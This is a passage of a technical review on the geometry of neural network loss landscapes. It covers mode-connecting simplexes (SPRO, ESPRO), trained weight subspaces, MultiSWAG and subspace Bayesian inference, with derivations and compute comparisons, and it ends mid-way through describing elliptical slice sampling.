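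The model makes two predictions about real networks. A path between two solutions should leave the straight line in one direction until it reaches the crossing of two wedges, then return to it from a different direction. At the crossing, the weights must satisfy the constraints of both wedges, so the number of short directions, in which the loss rises quickly, should be about $2s$ instead of $s$.

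Fort and Jastrzebski tested this on small convolutional networks with 16, 32 and 32 channels. They divided the straight line between two solutions into segments. From each division point, they minimised the training loss while moving only at right angles to the line. Joining the resulting points gave a low-loss path. On CIFAR-10, the displacements from the line were closely aligned within each half of the path but almost orthogonal between halves. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the number of short directions was about 300 at the solutions and higher in the middle of the path. Both results agree with the model.

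The same procedure works for $m + 1$ solutions. Their weighted averages fill an $m$-dimensional simplex, most of which has high loss. Fort and Jastrzebski started from points in this simplex and minimised the loss at each one, moving only in the $D - m$ directions perpendicular to the simplex. They found low-loss connectors up to $m = 10$, and the number of short directions in the middle grew with $m$, as expected if each solution lies on its own wedge. However, low loss at separately optimised points is weaker evidence than low loss over the whole surface. The toy model cannot explain the connections, because all its wedges pass through the origin by construction.

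The figure of 300 also suggests that the low-loss region has only a few hundred fewer dimensions than the whole weight space. A random flat slice of weight space generally hits a set with $s$ short directions once the slice has at least $s$ dimensions, just as a line in three-dimensional space generally hits a plane. Earlier researchers had found that training succeeds even when confined to a random slice with enough dimensions, and Fort and Jastrzebski noted that the required number for a convolutional network on this dataset was close to 300.

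Wedges would also limit weight averaging. Fort and Jastrzebski ran stochastic weight averaging with a cyclical learning rate on CIFAR-10. The averaged network performed well when the peak learning rate was low, but worse than a single saved network when it was high. They attributed this to the saved networks landing on different wedges. Averaging the networks' predictions avoids this problem because it doesn't use the weights between them.

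### Adding connecting points one at a time

Benton and colleagues developed simplicial pointwise random optimization (SPRO), which trains the corners of simplexes so that the average loss over the interior is low. A simplex with two independently trained solutions among its corners can't have low loss throughout, because the straight segment between them is one of its edges and the loss rises along it. SPRO therefore puts each solution in its own simplex, and the simplexes share their other corners, forming a simplicial complex. For example, two solutions $w_0$ and $w_1$ with two connecting points $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$ give the triangles $(w_0, \theta_0, \theta_1)$ and $(w_1, \theta_0, \theta_1)$, which meet along the edge from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$.

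As Benton and colleagues describe it, the method fixes each connecting point before it adds the next:

1. Train the solutions in the ordinary way and keep them fixed from then on.
2. Add a connecting point $\theta_j$, starting at the mean of all the vertices found so far.
3. For each batch of training data, draw $H = 5$ networks $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_H$ at random from the complex $\mathcal{K}$ and move $\theta_j$ so as to lower

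$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} L(\phi_h) \;-\; \lambda_j \log V(\mathcal{K}),$$

where $L$ is the loss on the batch and $V(\mathcal{K})$ is the total volume of the simplexes.

4. Fix $\theta_j$ and return to step 2.

Each sampled network is a weighted average of the vertices of one simplex, so the gradient of $L(\phi_h)$ with respect to a vertex $\theta_j$ is the network's ordinary gradient multiplied by that vertex's weight $a_j$. With two solutions and a single connecting point, the complex is two line segments that meet at the connecting point, and SPRO closely resembles the curve-fitting method of Garipov and colleagues. The main differences are SPRO's five samples per batch and its volume term.

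Without the volume term, nothing would stop a new vertex from settling inside the span of the old ones and adding no new direction. The volume of an $n$-dimensional simplex is $V = Bh/n$, where $B$ is the volume of the face opposite the new vertex and $h$ is the vertex's height above that face. Since the old vertices are fixed, only $h$ can change, and

$$-\lambda \log V = -\lambda \log h + \text{constant}.$$

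The penalty pushes the vertex directly away from the face with strength $\lambda / h$, so the push is strong when the simplex is nearly flat and weakens as the vertex moves away.

Volumes grow exponentially with the number of vertices, so Benton and colleagues set $\lambda_j = \lambda^* / \log V$, where $V$ is the volume of a randomly initialised complex of the same shape. The formula assumes that $V$ is above one, since otherwise $\lambda_j$ would be negative and favour flat simplexes. They chose $\lambda^* = 10^{-8}$ and argued that even very weak regularisation is enough to increase the volume, because the loss is nearly constant across the region. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was essentially the same for all the values of $\lambda^*$ they tried.

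In the VGG-16 experiments, ordinary training took 300 epochs and each connecting point took 20. If all five sampled networks process the whole batch, those 20 epochs require about as much computation as 100 ordinary ones, or about a third of the computation needed to train a new solution.

### Drawing networks evenly

The loss estimate in step 3 needs networks spread evenly over the complex. To draw one from a simplex with vertices $v_0, \dots, v_n$, Benton and colleagues draw independent numbers $y_0, \dots, y_n$ from an exponential distribution with mean one and set

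$$a_i = \frac{y_i}{\sum_j y_j}, \qquad \phi = \sum_{i=0}^{n} a_i v_i.$$

The weights $a_i$ then follow a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter equal to one, which is uniform over all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. The points $\phi$ are therefore uniform on the standard simplex, whose vertices are the unit vectors. Benton and colleagues saw no guarantee of uniformity on other simplexes and warned that their loss estimate might be biased. To check, they plotted samples from an ordinary triangle and from one stretched a hundredfold along one axis, and the two patterns looked alike.

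In fact the samples are exactly uniform on any simplex. Since the weights add up to one, the formula for $\phi$ can be rewritten as

$$\phi = v_0 + M\,(a_1, \dots, a_n)^\top,$$

where the columns of the matrix $M$ are the edges $v_i - v_0$. This is an affine map, meaning a linear map followed by a shift, and it multiplies the $n$-dimensional volume of every region by the same factor, $\sqrt{\det(M^\top M)}$. A region that makes up a quarter of the possible weights therefore becomes a quarter of the simplex and receives a quarter of the samples. The argument holds for any edge lengths and angles, provided that the simplex is not completely flat.

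To sample uniformly from a complex, the sampler first chooses a simplex with probability proportional to its volume, then samples uniformly within it. For two triangles with areas 6 and 2, the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4. Choosing each triangle half the time would make the samples three times as dense in the smaller one, so their average loss would no longer estimate the average over the complex.

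Uniform samples also tend to miss the corners of a high-dimensional simplex. The probability that a given vertex has a weight above $t$ is $(1-t)^n$. In ten dimensions, this is about 0.001 for $t = 0.5$, so only about 1% of samples are dominated by any one of the eleven vertices. For a regular simplex with $P$ vertices, the root mean squared distance of a sample from the centre is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{P+1}}$$

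of the distance from the centre to a vertex. This fraction is one half for a triangle and 29% for eleven vertices. A low average loss over uniform samples is therefore good evidence about the middle of a large simplex and weak evidence about its corners.

### Computing the volume

The vertices have millions of coordinates, but the volume of a simplex depends only on the distances between them. Let $Q$ be the table of squared distances, with the squared distance between vertices $i$ and $j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of $n+1$ ones. The Cayley-Menger formula is then

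$$V^2 = \frac{(-1)^{n+1}}{2^n (n!)^2}\,
\det\begin{pmatrix}
Q & \mathbf{1}\\
\mathbf{1}^\top & 0
\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has only $n + 2$ rows, so the calculation is quick. A right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 provides a check, since its area is 6:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}
0 & 9 & 16 & 1\\
9 & 0 & 25 & 1\\
16 & 25 & 0 & 1\\
1 & 1 & 1 & 0
\end{pmatrix} = -576,
\qquad
V^2 = \frac{-1}{4 \cdot 4}\,(-576) = 36.$$

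Benton and colleagues print the formula with a 1 in the bottom-right corner instead of a 0. This must be a misprint, because the 1 would give the triangle a squared area of −414.

Volumes of different dimensions have different units, just as lengths and areas do. Measuring the weights in units ten times smaller multiplies a two-dimensional volume by 100 and a ten-dimensional volume by $10^{10}$. The table shows how strongly the volume of a regular simplex, whose edges are all the same length, depends on its dimension.

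| Dimension | Volume with edges of length 10 | Edge length at a volume of $10^{-21}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43 | 0.00000000005 |
| 3 | 118 | 0.0000002 |
| 5 | 361 | 0.0002 |
| 10 | 286 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.97 |

The simplexes in the second column are equally wide, but their volume first rises with dimension and then falls. A simplex with a small volume is therefore not necessarily nearly flat.

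### How wide the joined region is

Benton and colleagues first tested whether a curve connecting two solutions can move sideways while the loss stays low. Following Garipov and colleagues, they joined two trained VGG networks by a chain with one bend and spent the first 40 epochs lowering the learning rate as usual. They then raised it and held it constant until epoch 75, so that the bend kept moving. They used SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the points SGD visits, to turn these positions into a distribution over bends. Each draw from it defines a different chain between the same two solutions. Individual samples were about 91.8% accurate, similar to individual samples from SWAG after ordinary training. Many low-loss chains therefore join the two solutions, though this test does not measure how many dimensions they span.

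With SPRO, Benton and colleagues then built low-loss complexes that joined four and seven independently trained solutions. These complexes go further than Fort and Jastrzebski's connectors because SPRO samples the loss throughout each simplex during training.

One experiment estimated the dimension by adding as many shared connecting points as possible to two VGG-16 solutions trained on CIFAR-10. With $k$ connecting points, each solution belongs to a simplex with $k + 1$ vertices and $k$ dimensions. The volume peaked at about $10^5$ and collapsed to about $10^{-4}$ with the eleventh connecting point. Networks sampled from the complexes classified more than 98% of the training images correctly.

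Since these two volumes need not have the same dimension, their ratio has no direct meaning. A regular eleven-dimensional simplex with edges of length 2.7 also has a volume of $10^{-4}$, and it is not flat at all. A better measure of collapse is the height $h$ of the last vertex above the others, which is a length. Rearranging the volume formula gives

$$h = \frac{11\,V_{11}}{V_{10}},$$

where $V_{10}$ and $V_{11}$ are the volumes with ten and eleven connecting points. If $V_{10}$ was still about $10^5$, the eleventh point stood only about $10^{-8}$ above the rest. If $V_{10}$ had already dropped to 1, the height was about 0.001. Both are tiny compared with the 50 units between the VGG-16 networks that Garipov and colleagues joined.

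Benton and colleagues found ten independent directions and concluded that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions. It may have more that the search missed. SPRO can find only flat-sided pieces, while the region may curve. Each new vertex must form a low-loss simplex with the earlier ones, which can no longer move, so a poor early choice may block later ones. The number of directions found also depends on how long and how hard the method pushes each vertex outwards. Counting equations, as in the previous section, suggests millions of dimensions for a network of this size, so the limit of ten probably comes from the search rather than the region.

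Benton and colleagues repeated the experiment with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on the MNIST digits, and varied the width of its layers. The volumes differed by several powers of ten and were generally largest for the widest networks. This fits the theory that spare neurons enlarge the low-loss region, but part of the increase may arise because wider networks have longer weight vectors. With the usual random starting weights, doubling the width of every layer roughly doubles the squared length of the weight vector. Distances between networks then grow by a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$, which alone multiplies a ten-dimensional volume by 32.

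They also applied SPRO to a vision transformer, an image classifier that treats a picture as a sequence of patches, after pretraining it on the large ImageNet photograph collection and fine-tuning it on CIFAR-100. The volume was only about $10^{-21}$. As the table shows, this volume could correspond to edge lengths of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in three dimensions or 0.045 in ten, so it cannot be compared with the VGG-16 result unless the dimensions match. A small region would not be surprising, because fine-tuning starts from weights that are already good and the learning rate for the connecting points was a tenth of that for VGG-16.

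Networks that share their early training give a much higher count. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network for a while, then made copies and finished training each one with the data in a different order. If the copies split late enough, random weighted averages of their final weights almost always had a lower training loss than the final networks. Randomly perturbing the final networks almost always raised the loss. Yunis also measured the spread of the final weights along each principal direction for more than 300 copies of a LeNet. The spread showed no sign of dropping to zero before the maximum possible number of directions, which is one fewer than the number of copies.

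The spread alone is weak evidence, since 300 points that differ by independent noise would also span 299 dimensions. The low loss of the averages is stronger evidence, but uniform samples from a regular simplex with 300 vertices are typically only about 6% as far from the centre as the vertices are, so such samples would leave most of the simplex untested. The copies also need their shared start to form a simplex with straight low-loss edges, because independently trained solutions have high loss on the straight lines between them. The figure of 300 therefore describes the region around one early training run, while the ten dimensions of SPRO describe a region that joins separate runs.

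### Training a whole simplex from random starts

SPRO needs finished solutions before it can begin. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, instead trained every corner of a simplex at once, starting from random weights. They also trained lines, which are simplexes with two endpoints, and quadratic Bezier curves. Their algorithm initialises $m$ endpoints $\omega_1, \dots, \omega_m$ independently, in the same way as $m$ ordinary networks, and repeats these steps for each batch:

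1. Draw averaging weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_m$ uniformly and form the network $\theta = \sum_i \alpha_i \omega_i$.
2. Compute the loss $\ell(\theta)$ on the batch.
3. Pick two endpoints $\omega_j$ and $\omega_k$ at random and add the penalty $\beta \cos^2(\omega_j, \omega_k)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors.
4. Update all the endpoints.

The gradient of the loss for each endpoint is a scaled copy of a single gradient,

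$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \omega_i} = \alpha_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta}.$$

For a line, with $\theta = (1-\alpha)\omega_1 + \alpha\omega_2$, the loss gradients for $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the gradient at $\theta$ multiplied by $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$. One pass through the network is therefore enough to update every endpoint, and training takes about as much computation as training one network. Updating several sets of weights adds little computation for convolutional networks. Splitting each batch into two or four groups, each with its own averaging weights, improved accuracy along the line.

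A quadratic approximation explains why the penalty is necessary. Let $\bar\omega$ be the midpoint of a line, $\delta = \omega_1 - \omega_2$ the difference between its endpoints, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the midpoint. If the loss is roughly quadratic along the line, its average there is

$$\mathbb{E}_\alpha\big[\ell(\theta)\big] \approx \ell(\bar\omega) + \frac{1}{24}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

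Training can reduce the second term by turning the line toward flatter directions or by shortening it. Weight decay shortens it further. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), the endpoints finished only 13 units apart on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they finished 40 units apart.

With $\beta = 1$, the endpoints on ImageNet finished nearly at right angles and about 127 units apart, compared with about 173 for two independently trained networks. On CIFAR-10 they stayed about as far apart as random starting weights. Wortsman and colleagues chose a right angle as the target because independently trained networks are also nearly orthogonal. They avoided rewarding distance directly because batch normalization often lets weights grow without changing the output, so the endpoints could have moved apart without becoming different networks. The separation did not come from the random starts,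 since starting both endpoints at the same weights made almost no difference after a few epochs.

Networks along much of the line were at least as accurate as a normally trained one, and accuracy was highest towards the middle. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that the midpoint lies further inside a flat region, which is also how Izmailov and colleagues explained stochastic weight averaging. The approximation above supports this explanation, since the average loss is the midpoint's loss plus a term that increases with curvature. Simplexes with more endpoints had more accurate midpoints, especially on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With separate averaging weights for each layer, the midpoint matched or beat stochastic weight averaging in every comparison where both methods stored the same number of weight settings.

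These gains depended on longer training for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A line trained for 100 epochs was slightly less accurate than a normally trained network, but when both were trained for 200 epochs, the line matched or exceeded it. For WideResNet-50, a larger network, 100 epochs were enough.

To test whether networks on the same line computed different functions, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the predictions of pairs at positions $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. Depending on the architecture and dataset, pairs near the ends of a line approached, matched or exceeded the accuracy of an ensemble of two independently trained networks, with half as much training. Averaging improved accuracy much less for lines trained without the penalty. Networks on the same ImageNet line also differed in accuracy on images with added snow or altered contrast, even when their accuracy on clean images was similar.

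In one test, Wortsman and colleagues trained a line of WideResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 300 epochs and took two networks from just beyond its ends, at $\alpha = -0.05$ and $\alpha = 1.05$. Each was no more accurate than a network trained normally for 100 epochs, but an ensemble of the two was clearly more accurate than an ensemble of two such 100-epoch networks. This shows that two networks can make usefully different predictions without a high loss on the straight line between them. It doesn't show that the method needs less training, because the line took 300 epochs and the two ordinary networks took 200 in total.

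SPRO shows that solutions from separate training runs belong to a common low-loss region, but it has to connect them through extra vertices. Wortsman and colleagues found large low-loss simplexes in which straight paths connect all the networks, but they trained the endpoints together, so their result doesn't show whether separate runs are connected.

Adding endpoints did not always produce better ensembles. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of six networks drawn at random from a simplex with six endpoints was less accurate than averaging those of two networks from opposite ends of a line. Uniform sampling is one likely reason, because samples from a regular simplex with six vertices are typically only 38% as far from the centre as the vertices are. The endpoints were also closer together in larger simplexes, because the penalty acts on one random pair per batch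 and therefore acts on each pair less often when there are more pairs.

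## Averaging predictions over simplexes

One can form an ensemble from a low-loss simplex by sampling networks from it and averaging their predicted probabilities. Benton and colleagues extended SPRO into such a method, ESPRO (ensembling with SPRO). ESPRO builds a small simplex from each of several independently trained networks, so the ensemble includes different solutions as well as variations on each one.

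### Growing a simplex from one solution

ESPRO builds simplexes that share no vertices, unlike those SPRO uses to join two solutions. It starts from a single trained network $w_j$, whereas the connecting curves need two, and adds vertices one at a time with SPRO's usual training objective. The first new vertex gives a segment, the second a triangle and the third a tetrahedron.

Repeating this for $J$ solutions gives $J$ separate simplexes, which together form the complex $\mathcal{K}$. The prediction is a Monte Carlo average over $S$ networks drawn uniformly from $\mathcal{K}$.

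The volume term rewards distance between weights, but a vertex could in principle increase that distance by moving in a direction that leaves the network's function unchanged. Benton and colleagues therefore compared the functions themselves, using a toy problem in which an eight-layer network separates two interleaved spirals of points. Networks sampled from one tetrahedron all fitted the training data almost perfectly, but their boundaries between the spirals visibly differed, both among the data and towards the edges of the plane.

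### A posterior that is flat on a few triangles

As Bayesian inference, ESPRO replaces the posterior with

$$q(w) = \begin{cases} 1/V(\mathcal{K}) & \text{if } w \in \mathcal{K},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $V(\mathcal{K})$ is the total volume of the simplexes. This is a crude approximation. On CIFAR-10, a rise of only 0.0001 in the loss per image lowers the posterior density by a factor of about 150, so even a very flat triangle need not have uniform density. Like a curve, a triangle also has no volume in weight space, so the true posterior assigns it a probability of zero.

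The formula also weights each solution by the volume of its simplex. If the simplex around $w_j$ has volume $V_j$, the networks from that simplex have total weight $V_j / V(\mathcal{K})$ in the average. A triangle with edges 10% longer than another's gets 21% more weight. In a correct Bayesian average, the weight would depend on the posterior probability of the whole region around $w_j$, in every direction, and the area of one triangle gives little information about that probability.

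These faults may not matter much for prediction. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that the aim is to estimate the integral over predictions, which does not require an accurate approximation of the posterior. When an ensemble is limited to a few dozen networks, choosing networks whose predictions differ can therefore be better than sampling them strictly in proportion to their posterior probability.

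Wilson and Izmailov count deep ensembles as approximate Bayesian averages on the same grounds. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had distinguished the two because a Bayesian average narrows to a single model as data accumulate. According to Wilson and Izmailov, a deep ensemble does too, because all its members have the same architecture and are fitted to the same data. However, their argument makes it easy for a method to count as Bayesian, and the quality of the approximation must then be judged by test scores.

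### A Gaussian around each solution

Wilson and Izmailov's own method, MultiSWAG, is the closest relative of ESPRO. It runs SWAG several times from different random starts and combines the resulting Gaussians. With $K$ runs, the approximate posterior is

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{N}(w;\, \hat w_k, \hat\Sigma_k),$$

as *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) writes it. Every solution gets the same weight, however wide its region is.

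The two methods also sample from different regions of weight space. A SWAG Gaussian has some variance in every direction. An ESPRO triangle spans only two directions, but the volume term pushes its corners outwards, possibly to places SGD would not have reached. Neither method measures how far the posterior extends. The width of the Gaussian depends on SGD's learning rate, and the width of the triangle depends on the strength of the volume term and the length of training.

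Wilson and Izmailov tested the case for using several solutions on a regression problem small enough for a nearly exact answer. They combined 200 chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an MCMC method that uses gradients to take long steps, to get this answer. A deep ensemble of 50 networks came closer to it than variational inference, which here fitted one simple distribution around a single solution and was far too confident in the gaps between the data. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer still, but drawing more samples from the variational distribution barely helped.

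They then tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. They used a PreResNet-20, a small residual network, and drew 20 networks from each Gaussian. On heavily blurred images, MultiSWAG had a clearly lower NLL than a deep ensemble with the same number of independent training runs, even with many runs. On lightly blurred images, its advantage was greatest with only a few runs. The other corruptions showed similar trends.

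In another experiment, Wilson and Izmailov varied the width of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and randomly reshuffled 20% of the labels. The error of ordinarily trained networks fell, rose and fell again as width increased, a pattern known as double descent. SWAG around one solution reduced the rise, and MultiSWAG removed it.

MultiSWAG takes no more training than a deep ensemble, but with 20 samples from each of three runs, 60 networks must process every input. Wilson and Izmailov therefore also tested MultiSWA, which keeps only the mean of each Gaussian. MultiSWA needs the same amount of computation as a deep ensemble for both training and prediction, but it still did better on the corrupted images. Part of the apparent benefit of sampling around each solution may thus come from moving the solution to a better point in weight space.

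### Test error and the training budget

Benton and colleagues compared ESPRO with deep ensembles of VGG-16 networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. An ensemble of three independently trained networks had a test error of about 6.2%, and extending each network to a triangle reduced the error to about 5.7%. ESPRO had a lower error than a deep ensemble for every number of independent solutions they tried, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, they extended the simplexes up to tetrahedra, and each additional vertex improved the results further.

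Adding a vertex in ESPRO takes far fewer epochs than training a new network. With a VGG-16, each added vertex took 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, while training from scratch took 200 and 300. On CIFAR-10, ESPRO also had lower test error than deep ensembles at every total training budget that Benton and colleagues plotted. They concluded in their 2021 ICML paper that ESPRO trains faster than an equally accurate deep ensemble.

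Counting epochs understates the compute SPRO uses, though, because SPRO runs five sampled networks per batch. If each network processes the whole batch, training a vertex for 10 epochs takes as much compute as 50 ordinary epochs, and a triangle needs two new vertices. The table compares the compute needed for three solutions.

| | Deep ensemble of three | ESPRO with three triangles |
|---|---|---|
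| CIFAR-10 training, in epochs | 600 | 660 |
| CIFAR-10 training, with five networks per batch counted | 600 | 900 |
| CIFAR-100 training, in epochs | 900 | 1,020 |
| CIFAR-100 training, with five networks per batch counted | 900 | 1,500 |
| Weight settings to store | 3 | 9 |
| Networks run for each prediction | 3 | 25 or 75 |

By this count, three triangles take as much training as 4.5 separate networks on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-100. The right comparison for the 5.7% is therefore a deep ensemble of four or five networks, which would have a lower error than an ensemble of three. ESPRO may still do better, but by a smaller margin than when both methods use the same number of solutions.

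### The price of each prediction

The last row of the table gives two numbers because the paper is ambiguous. Benton and colleagues use 25 samples for the whole ensemble in their main experiments, but their appendix describes 25 samples from each simplex. Benton (2023) repeats the figure of 25 in the doctoral thesis *Function Space Reasoning for Gaussian Processes and Neural Networks* without specifying which is meant. The choice affects the average as well as the amount of computation, because drawing 25 networks uniformly from the whole complex weights each simplex by its volume, while drawing 25 from each simplex weights the simplexes equally.

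Either way, the deep ensemble runs three networks on each image and ESPRO runs at least 25. The difference hardly matters in an experiment with 10,000 test images, but it would matter in a system that answers requests all day. Training on one image takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so training a VGG-16 for 200 epochs on 50,000 images takes about as much as 30 million forward passes. Compared with a deep ensemble of four networks, ESPRO with 25 samples needs 21 extra passes per prediction. After about 1.4 million predictions, the extra passes have used as much computation as training a fifth network. With 75 samples, this happens after about 420,000 predictions.

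Some benchmarks now report how much computation inference takes. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which describes a software library for uncertainty estimation, lists it next to accuracy and calibration. In one of its comparisons, a single network needs 23 billion floating-point operations and a deep ensemble needs 93 billion. A variational Bayesian network, which averages over repeated draws of its weights, needs 372 billion. With the same base network, 25 ESPRO samples would need about 580 billion.

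Benton and colleagues chose 25 samples as the best compromise between accuracy and the compute needed for prediction, but fewer might be better for many uses. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a predicted probability across the complex, the average of $S$ independent draws has variance $\sigma^2/S$ around the exact average. Going from one draw to 25 removes 96% of this variance, and going from one to five already removes 80%.

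At the extreme, one could keep only the centre of each triangle, as MultiSWA keeps only the mean of each Gaussian. The ensemble would have three members and need the same computation per prediction as an ordinary deep ensemble of the same size. Networks at the middle of a low-loss simplex are often more accurate than ordinarily trained ones, so this would be a strong baseline. It would also help separate disagreement within each triangle from better individual networks as possible sources of ESPRO's gain.

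Batch normalization adds further computation because its averages must be recomputed for each sampled network. The VGG-16 networks did not use it, but for ResNet-56 Benton and colleagues ran 100 minibatches of training data through every sample. With 128 images per minibatch, doing this for 25 networks amounts to about six passes through the training set, without the more computationally intensive backward step. This is a modest amount of computation if the same 25 networks are used for all later predictions, but it would be impractical to repeat with new samples for every input.

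### Uncertainty away from the training data

Benton and colleagues also tested whether ESPRO's predictions become less certain where there is no training data. They took a randomly initialised two-layer network as the true function and generated noisy observations in three intervals, from −7 to −5, −1 to 1 and 5 to 7. They fitted networks to the data and plotted the spread of the predictions. ESPRO's uncertainty bands widened between and beyond the intervals, and they were wider than those of a deep ensemble or of Bayesian inference in a plane containing a connecting curve.

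Benton and colleagues considered the wider bands more realistic. The plots only partly support this, because a band can also be too wide. Unlike Wilson and Izmailov's regression test, this one had no nearly exact posterior for comparison, although the problem was small enough to compute one.

The test on corrupted CIFAR-10 images is more informative because predictions can be scored against correct answers. It compared ESPRO with deep ensembles, MultiSWA and MultiSWAG at increasing levels of corruption. ESPRO was the most accurate, and after temperature scaling it generally had the lowest NLL. The paper describes the corruption as Gaussian noise in one place and Gaussian blur in another. These are different tests, because noise adds random values to the pixels while blur removes fine detail.

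All the methods were badly overconfident before temperature scaling, so averaging over simplexes did not by itself produce trustworthy probabilities. Temperature scaling makes the comparison fairer in one respect, since a method shouldn't win merely because its competitors need a simple correction. But someone who wants to use ESPRO on shifted data has to choose a temperature first, and the results of Maddox and colleagues suggest that one tuned on the original data may not work well there.

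### Simplexes that join solutions

ESPRO's simplexes are separate from one another, so its results do not depend on solutions being connected. Benton and colleagues also averaged predictions over the simplexes that SPRO builds between different solutions, but reported in their appendix that the resulting ensembles were not strong. This is a more direct test than ESPRO of whether a connected region is a good source of samples, and the result is discouraging.

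The geometry suggests one reason. Take two solutions $w_0$ and $w_1$ in triangles that share the corners $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$. The centres of the triangles are

$$\frac{w_0 + \theta_0 + \theta_1}{3} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{w_1 + \theta_0 + \theta_1}{3},$$

and they are only a third as far apart as the solutions themselves. With $k$ shared vertices the fraction is $1/(k+1)$, or a tenth for nine of them. Uniform samples from the two simplexes therefore have most of their weights in common, on average, and are likely to make similar predictions. ESPRO avoids this because its simplexes share no corners. A different sampling rule that favours the outer corners might get more out of the connected version.

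ESPRO gained little with the vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Networks that start from the same pretrained weights may make more similar predictions than networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuning a large pretrained network is now the usual way to build an image classifier, so this negative result matters more than it did in 2021, although it covers only one kind of model and one dataset.

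Independent replications of ESPRO are hard to find. Benton's thesis presents the original experiments again, with the same comparisons and figures for training compute. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) says that deep ensembles are still widely regarded as the empirical state of the art for uncertainty estimation in large models, despite the computation they require. As a less demanding alternative, it presents ensembles of only the last layer, which don't require mapping the low-loss region.

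## Sampling the posterior inside a low-dimensional slice

ESPRO draws networks evenly from its simplexes, regardless of how the loss varies inside them. *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) accounts for this variation by sampling networks from a flat slice of weight space in proportion to their posterior density. The largest network in the paper had 36 million weights, far too many for most sampling methods, but the slices had only two to ten dimensions.

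### Inference over a few coordinates

A slice consists of the weight settings

$$w = \hat w + Pz = \hat w + z_1 v_1 + \dots + z_K v_K,$$

where $\hat w$ is a fixed point, usually a trained solution, and the columns of the matrix $P$ are $K$ fixed directions $v_1, \dots, v_K$. The coordinates $z$ are the only unknowns. Subspace inference has five steps:

1. Choose $\hat w$ and $P$.
2. Place a prior on $z$, usually a Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$.
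3. Define the likelihood of $z$ as the likelihood of the corresponding network, $p(D \mid z) = p(D \mid w = \hat w + Pz)$.
4. Draw samples $z_1, \dots, z_S$ from the posterior $p(z \mid D) \propto p(D \mid z)\,p(z)$.
5. Convert each sample into weights $\hat w + Pz_s$ and average the predictions of these networks.

Sampling inside a low-dimensional slice takes less computation because the sampler has to try fewer points, though computing the likelihood at each one still means running all the training data through the network. Izmailov and colleagues give estimates of how the number of points grows with the dimension $d$: as $d^2$ for Metropolis–Hastings, the classic MCMC method, and as $d^{5/4}$ for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that going from 36 million dimensions to five reduces the number of points by a factor of about $5 \times 10^{13}$ for Metropolis–Hastings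 and $4 \times 10^8$ for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

### Three ways to choose a slice

The simplest slice is centred on an SWA solution (the average of weights that SGD visits) and uses random directions, where each $v_i$ is a vector of random Gaussian numbers scaled to length one. Generating these directions takes almost no computation, but they carry little information about the network. In a space of $d$ dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along any given direction. For a ResNet-164 with 1.7 million weights, this is about 0.0008, so a random slice barely moves along the directions that most affect the network's predictions.

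Another slice follows the directions in which SGD itself moves:

1. Start from a trained network and continue SGD with a high, constant learning rate.
2. Save the weights after each epoch and average them to get the SWA solution, which becomes $\hat w$.
3. Subtract the saved weights from the average to get a set of deviations, keeping the last 20.
4. Find the principal components of the deviations, which are the orthogonal directions in which the saved weights vary most. Keep the first few and scale each in proportion to the variation along it.

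Even for the network with 36 million weights, computing the components exactly took four minutes on a laptop, while training the network took about eight hours on a GPU.

The last slice is a plane that contains a low-loss curve between two separately trained solutions $w_0$ and $w_1$. Its centre $\hat w$ is the midpoint of $w_0$ and $w_1$. The direction $v_1$ points from the centre to $w_0$, and $v_2$ points to the middle of the curve, $w_{1/2}$. Training both solutions and the curve takes about three times as much computation as training one network.

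If the curve is a quadratic Bezier curve, it has a simple shape in these coordinates. Rearranging its formula gives

$$\phi(t) - \hat w = (1 - 2t)\,(w_0 - \hat w) + 4t(1-t)\,(w_{1/2} - \hat w).$$

With $a$ and $b$ as the distances from the centre to $w_0$ and to $w_{1/2}$, the curve is the parabola

$$z_2 = b\left(1 - \frac{z_1^2}{a^2}\right).$$

The region of high posterior density is therefore a bent ridge, which is a hard shape for many inference methods.

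### Elliptical slice sampling

To sample from the slices, Izmailov and colleagues mostly used elliptical slice sampling, an MCMC method for posteriors with a Gaussian prior. (The "slice" in its name is a set of points whose likelihood is above a threshold, not a slice of weight space.) Murray, Adams and MacKay (2010), in *Elliptical slice sampling*, developed it from an earlier method that mixes the current point with a random draw from the prior. The earlier method needs a step size, which users often have to find by trial runs, and it stays where it is whenever it rejects a proposal. The elliptical version finds a suitable step by itself. From a current point $z$, it works as follows:

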